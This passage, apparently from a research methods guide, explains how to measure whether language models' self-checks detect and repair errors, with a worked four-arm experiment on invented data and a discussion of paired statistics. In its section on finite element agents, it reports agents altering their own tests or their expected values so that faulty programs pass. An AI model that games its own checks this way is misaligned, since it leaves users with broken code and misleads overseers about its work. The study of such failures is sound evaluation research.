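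In the formula, wrong guesses are a source of false alarms. On AIME 2024, the models' direct answers were right on at most 3.3% of problems, while their reasoned answers were right on 63% to 77%, so a conflict between the two is almost no evidence that the reasoning is wrong. To test for this cause, one can collect direct answers to the same questions and see whether the model rechecks its correct reasoned answers more often when the direct answers differ.

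### Checks that share the error or can't expose it

When the first answer is wrong, the next question is whether the check could have revealed the error. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined this in agents that write programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. Six models attempted 17 tasks with two kinds of agent software, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) failed an independent evaluation.

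Three language models read the record of each failed run and labelled what had gone wrong with the agent's own checks. A fourth model settled the 145 cases where they disagreed. A run could have several labels.

| What went wrong | Cases | Share of the 249 | Reason for the failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few conditions | 182 | 73.1% | Too weak |
| The agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 175 | 70.3% | Too weak |
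| The tests shared an error or unproven assumption with the program | 71 | 28.5% | Repeated the error |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% | Kept its answer |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 15 | 6.0% | Tested a different version |
| The pass criteria were too loose | 11 | 4.4% | Too weak |

GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement the program was meant to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected results, so its tests passed while four of the five independent checks failed.

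These shares come only from failed runs, so they don't give the detection rate d. To calculate d, a tester would also need to count the errors that the agents caught and fixed before submitting. Narrow tests may have been just as common in successful runs, where the program happened to be right.

A tester can measure a check's strength by applying it to one right answer and several wrong ones. Hamdi and colleagues did this in a separate part of the study, where 15 models wrote tests without running any code. A test succeeded only if a correct program passed it and all of the deliberately faulty programs failed it. Success rates ranged from 34.7% to 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects errors.

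To find out whether a check repeats the original error, the tester can give the model the question and the proposed answer without the working, and ask it to check the answer several times. If these checks find the error much more often than the original check did, the working probably misled the model. If they make the same mistake, the model probably misunderstands the problem, and more checks of the same kind won't help.

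Hamdi and colleagues tried a version of this separation in which one agent wrote the program and another tested it without seeing the source code or the first agent's conversation. In one run, Fable 5.1's program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly but failed GPT-6 Astra's tests with other loads and shapes. Fable then corrected two errors in the calculation, and the final program passed the independent evaluation.

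When Astra wrote the program and Fable tested it, the estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote a program in a single response. This comparison overstates the evidence for a separate tester, because the models also couldn't run or revise code when they wrote a single response. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model as a single agent that checked its own work.

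### Keeping an answer after the check exposes the error

If a check reveals the error and the final answer stays wrong, the model may have missed the error or rejected the evidence. *When to Trust Tools?* uses a judge model to sort cases by whether the tested model followed its own reasoning, followed the program's output, or met no conflict between them. The tester should sort only the cases where the program was right.

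Some of the finite element agents altered the evidence against their programs instead of just ignoring it. In a problem about permanently deformed metal, Kimi K3 wrote a test with a correct expected value. When its program gave a different result, the model replaced that value with a calculation that matched the program. The revised test passed, but the program failed three of the five independent checks.

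To tell whether the model missed the evidence or rejected it, the tester can cut the trace after the check's result and add a plain sentence such as "The program's result, 369, differs from your answer, 359." If the model now changes its answer, it had probably missed the conflict. If it keeps 359, it is giving its own working more weight than the program's result. The tester should also add such a sentence to cases where the program is wrong and the model is right, because some models may change their answers after any objection.

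### Seeing the error without being able to repair it

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) measured what happened after models detected an error, both when they revised their own answers and when several models debated. In every group of runs with enough detections to analyse, the replacement answer was wrong more than half the time. The lowest rate was 53%, for Gemini on graduate-level science questions, with a lower bound of 44%, so that group might have repaired slightly more than half of its detected errors. Better detection alone would bring only modest gains in these settings because r was mostly below 0.5.

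Testers should measure detection and repair in the same runs, because multiplying a detection rate from one experiment by a repair rate from another can give the wrong number of corrections. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested detecting, locating and correcting errors as separate abilities in older models. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. A model that rarely reports errors when asked may still fix them when it tries again.

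The simplest test of repair is to tell the model that its answer is wrong, which sets d to 1. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) did this with eight models on an open-ended task. The models had to write new questions, without copying existing ones, for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Three language models judged the questions, and people who rechecked a sample agreed with them only moderately.

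Only 59 of the first 256 questions were valid. The researchers told each model which questions had failed, asked it to explain why and write advice for itself, and had it try again. They compared three forms of advice with a plain retry. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. That gain is a best case for reflection, because the models retried only failed questions and couldn't make any valid ones invalid.

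Weatherhead and colleagues report that 85.36% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original kind of failure, such as copying an existing question. That percentage counts only the 567 attempts that failed again, of which 484 were repeats. If each of the 197 failed questions was retried four times, there were 788 attempts, and about 61% of them repeated the original kind of failure.

Chance would produce many repeats, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The researchers estimated that 74.69% of the failed attempts would match the original failure by chance, and the actual rate was 10.7 points higher. A plain retry did about as well as two of the three forms of advice. The third, an explanation of the failure, did better on average, but the difference wasn't significant in six of the eight models. Most of the gain therefore probably came from having another attempt rather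 than from the model understanding its mistake.

A tester can make the same comparison on any task. In one group of runs, the model continues from its wrong answer after being told it is wrong. In the other, it starts over with only the question. If both groups are right equally often, r is no higher than the chance of success on a fresh attempt. If the first group does worse, seeing the old working is making the error harder to fix.

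### Tests written by software agents

Programming agents often write their own tests while fixing a bug, but an agent can pass its own tests without being helped by them. As with other checks, comparing runs with and without tests would mix the tests' effect with the difficulty of the bug. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a paired design to avoid this. Six models each attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, giving 3,000 baseline runs. Four of the models then attempted every task again with revised prompts, and the study paired each new run with the same model's baseline run on the same task, giving 2,000 pairs. The benchmark's own tests decide whether each task is solved, so an agent can't pass by writing easy tests.

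To measure the effect of the agent's tests with this design, the tester should revise the prompt so that it changes only how many tests the agent writes. The tester also needs repeated baseline runs to measure how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. The agent may replace formal tests with short scripts that print values, in which case the revised prompt removes the tests but not the checking.

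*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) gave Agentless, a bug-fixing system, a small, relevant selection of the project's own tests and tests that a separate tool wrote to reproduce the bug. The rate of solved tasks rose by 9.4–12.9%. Replacing only the default selection of project tests raised it by 2.4–4.1%. These results don't show what an agent gains from tests it writes itself, since those may share its misunderstanding of the bug. If an agent's own tests bring no gain, the tester can replace them with tests like these and rerun the agent. An improvement would mean that the original tests were too weak or repeated the agent's error. No improvement would suggest that the agent ignores failing tests or can't repair the program.

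## A complete test, worked with numbers

One claim to test is that a model verifies its answers with code after reinforcement learning. *R1-Code-Interpreter* makes a similar claim, based on the rising share of answers in which GPT-4o found a program that checked earlier work. In one example, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks, one program finds a list of moves and a second prints "Correct". *SRPO* shows a model solving a mathematics problem and then, unprompted, writing a program to verify the solution. Neither paper measured what the answers would have been without the checks.

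The test below would measure that. All its data are invented.

### Four continuations from the same point

The tester runs the trained model on a set of problems and looks in each trace for the first point where the model has stated an answer and is about to run a program to check it. The tester keeps 200 problems whose traces have such a point, without looking at how the traces ended. The stated answer is right on 148 and wrong on 52.

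The model then continues from each point in four arms:

| Arm | What happens at the stopping point | Wrong answers repaired (of 52) | Right answers spoiled (of 148) | Right at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | The tester closes the reasoning and forces an answer | 0 | 0 | 148 (74%) |
| Real result | The program runs and the model continues | 12 | 4 | 156 (78%) |
| No tool | A message says the interpreter is unavailable, and the model continues | 6 | 4 | 150 (75%) |
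| False result | A plausible wrong number replaces the output, and the model continues | 4 | 30 | 122 (61%) |

The false number must differ from both the right answer and the model's own answer. If the model calls the interpreter again, it must get the same error message or false number. For simplicity, the forced answer in this example always matches the stated one.

The closest published design is the calculator trial by Zhang and colleagues, which had the last three arms but covered only 100 problems. It also changed the results starting with the first call, rather than after the model had stated an answer.

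### What the first three arms measure

With the real result, the model repairs 12 answers, spoils 4 and replaces 5 wrong answers with other wrong ones. That makes 21 changed answers, so 179 of 200, or 89.5%, stay the same. Corrective checks make up 6% of the total and harmful ones 2%. The accuracy gains are

net gain from the check = 78% − 74% = 4 points

gain from further thinking = 75% − 74% = 1 point

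gain from the tool's result = 78% − 75% = 3 points

Without the no-tool arm, the tester would credit the program with all 4 points.

The share of checks that improve accuracy is useful but needs context. The same 12 corrections are 6% of the checks, 23% of the wrong answers and 57% of the changed answers. The model also made 6 corrections with no tool, so the program's output accounts for only about half of the 12. A clear report would include both the 6% of checks that were corrective and the 2% that were harmful, compared with 3% and 2% when the tool was unavailable.

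These percentages cover only problems on which the model started a check. If the 200 problems came from a benchmark of 500 and the model ran no checks on the other 300, the gain over the whole benchmark would be 8 / 500, or 1.6 percentage points.

### What the false result adds

A model could score 78% with real results whether it checks the program's number or copies it, and the false results help to show which it does. With false results, the model abandons 30 of its 148 right answers (20%), compared with 4 when it has no tool, and its accuracy is 14 points lower.

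False results spoiled an extra 18% of the 148 answers they could spoil, and real results repaired an extra 12% of the 52 they could repair. These rates are closer than the 14-point loss and 3-point gain because there were more answers to spoil than to repair.

To interpret the 20%, the tester also needs to know what the program printed in the 52 cases where the stated answer was wrong. Suppose it printed the right answer in 20 of them and repeated the model's error in the rest. If all 12 repairs came from those 20 cases, the model accepted 60% of true contradictions and 20% of false ones, which is good evidence that it weighs the program's output against its working. If the program instead printed the right answer in all 52 cases, the accuracy figures would be the same, but the model would have accepted only 23% of true contradictions. It would be almost as likely to accept a false result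 as a true one, so it would be hard to justify saying that it verifies its answers.

### Whether 4 points could be luck

Each problem appears in every arm, so the tester can compare the arms problem by problem. McNemar's test compares two arms using only the problems on which they disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 answers and breaks 1. The gain is (8 − 1) / 20, or 35 percentage points, and the test leaves out the other 11 problems.

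In the worked data, the real-result and answer-at-once arms disagree on 16 problems, with 12 repairs and 4 spoiled answers. If the check had no effect on accuracy, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ = 5,034 / 65,536 = 0.077

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 16 tosses, and the 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. The result isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

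This is the exact version of the test, and other versions lead to a different conclusion. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly this split, 0.028, which gives a p-value of 0.049. The asymptotic version, which uses a normal approximation, gives 0.046. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions at a 5% threshold in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact test's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, which makes it too cautious, and they advise against using it. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%.

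The case for the mid-p test is strong, but a result that depends on the choice of test is still borderline. The tester should choose the version before seeing the data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found the same disagreement on a public leaderboard, where a gap of 0.46 points over 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 under one version of the test and 0.054 under the exact version.

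A confidence interval is more informative than the verdict. For each problem, take the difference between the two arms (1 for a repair, −1 for a spoiled answer, 0 otherwise). Then

variance of the differences = 16/200 − 0.04² = 0.0784

standard error = √(0.0784 / 200) = 0.0198, or about 2 points

The 95% interval is 4 ± 3.9 points, or roughly 0.1 to 7.9. The check could be worth almost nothing or nearly 8 points.

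The 3 points credited to the tool's result are even less certain. Testing them requires comparing the real-result and no-tool arms directly, and the table doesn't show which problems the two disagree on. If the 6 problems repaired without the tool were all among the 12 repaired with it, and both arms spoiled the same 4 answers, the split would be 6 to 0 and p would be 0.03. With no overlap at all, the split would be 16 to 10 and p would be 0.33. The tester therefore needs to save every arm's answer to every problem, not just the totals. The harm from false results is clear either way, since even with no overlap the split favors the no-tool arm 36 to 8 and p is below 0.001.

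Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, so one of them may look significant by chance. To address this, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) fixes its planned comparisons in writing before running the main set and adjusts its p-values for all 40 tests. Here the main comparison should be between the real-result arm and the answer-at-once arm to test whether checking helps, or between the real-result arm and the no-tool arm to test whether the program's output helps.

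### How many problems would settle it

Kotawala gives the number of problems a paired test needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gain²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For the worked data,

N = 7.84 × 0.0784 / 0.04² ≈ 385

So the test needs nearly twice as many problems. The exact test needs somewhat more still, because its chance of detecting a real difference was about 3 percentage points lower in Kotawala's simulations.

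The true gain may also be smaller than 4 points. If 5% of checks were corrective and 3% harmful, the gain would be 2 points and the tester would need about 1,560 problems, roughly four times as many as for a 4-point gain.

This calculation assumes that the problems are independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar problems, such as ten versions of one template with different numbers, and a check that helps on one version will probably help on the others. The required number then increases by the design effect:

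design effect = 1 + (problems per group − 1) × correlation within a group

With ten versions per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test needs about 730 problems instead of 385. The increase can be much larger. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's estimate of the questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 after allowing for differences between subjects. Estimates of error also tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, so 20 templates would be too few, even with 200 problems.

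### Several runs from each point

To measure the noise floor, the tester repeats the real-result arm from the same 200 points. Suppose the two runs differ on 16 problems, and each run is right on 8 of them. The real-result and answer-at-once arms also differed on 16 problems, so the number of changes is no evidence that the check did anything. The only evidence is that the changes between those arms split 12 to 4, while the changes between the repeated runs split 8 to 8.

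Similar totals can hide this noise. In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one set and 8 of the same 18 in a retest, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of them.

Running each arm several times from each point reduces the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from the model's randomness. Only the second part shrinks with more runs. In the worked data, two runs disagree 8% of the time, and half of that, 0.04, is the variance due to chance. The forced answers never vary, so they add nothing. The other 0.0384 of the 0.0784 reflects real differences in how much the check helps on each problem. With eight runs per point,

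variance = 0.0384 + 0.04 / 8 = 0.0434

and the required number of problems falls from 385 to about 213. With 100 runs per point it would still be about 190. Eight runs on 213 problems use far more compute than one run on 385, so repeated runs make sense mainly when problems are scarce, as with the 30 problems in each year's AIME.

Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

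Eight runs from each of 200 points produce 1,600 traces per arm, but the traces are not independent, because the eight runs on one problem share the same question, the same earlier working and often the same mistake. If the gain is still 4 points, averaging the eight runs for each problem and computing the standard error from the 200 averages gives an interval of 1.1 to 6.9. Treating all 1,600 traces as independent gives an interval of 2.6 to 5.4, which is too narrow by about half.

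McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result per problem, so it doesn't work on these averages. A paired bootstrap does:

1. Draw 200 problems at random from the 200, allowing repeats. Each problem brings all its runs in both arms.
2. Compute the gain in accuracy on the drawn problems.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

### The claim the data support

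The single-run data support this statement: "On 200 problems where the trained model was about to check a stated answer with code, running the check and continuing corrected 12 wrong answers and made 4 right answers wrong, a net gain of 4 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 7.9). Accuracy was 3 points higher than when the tool was unavailable, but that difference may be due to chance. When the program returned a false result, the model abandoned 30 of its 148 right answers."

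Several stronger claims go beyond the data:

| Stronger claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Code checks raise the model's accuracy by 4 points | A narrower interval, and the problems on which the model ran no check |
| The program's output corrects the model's mistakes | A direct comparison of the real-result and no-tool arms, on more problems |
| The model verifies its answers | What the program printed when the stated answer was wrong |
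| Nearly 90% of the checks were wasted | A measure of whether confirming checks improved the model's confidence |
| Reinforcement learning taught the model to verify | The same four arms on the model before reinforcement learning |

The last row is the original claim, and it needs the most additional data. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on 37 test tasks from 60.1% to 72.4%, but that gain includes everything the model learned. To isolate checking, the tester would compare the net gain from checks before and after training. If the net gain rose from 1 point to 4, and the two gains varied independently with the same variance as in the worked data, detecting the 3-point rise would take about 1,370 problems. The earlier model may rarely run a check at these points, so each model should continue from both models' traces.

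### Judging someone else's report

These questions apply to any report that a model's checks work:

- **What is the denominator?** "6% of checks", "23% of wrong answers" and "57% of changed answers" can all describe the same 12 corrections. If the figure is the share of answers that contain a check, as in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, it could reach 100% without a single correction.
- **Does the report count harms?** A report of 12 corrections should also give the number of right answers that became wrong. Without it, the net gain is unknown.
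- **Which arm is the comparison?** Comparing with an immediate answer gives the value of the check and all the thinking after it. Comparing with an unavailable tool gives the value of the result, and comparing with a false result adds the harm that the false result does.
- **Does the report give the noise floor?** If 10% of answers change after a check, the reader needs to know how many change when the same run is simply repeated.
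- **Are the intervals computed by problem?** An interval based on thousands of traces from a few dozen problems is probably much too narrow.
- **How did the researchers choose the cases?** Keeping only traces that ended right removes every harm, and keeping only problems with a check can make the gain look larger than it is over the whole benchmark.
- **Did the model before training take the same test?** Without that comparison, the report can describe what the trained model does but can't credit the training for it.
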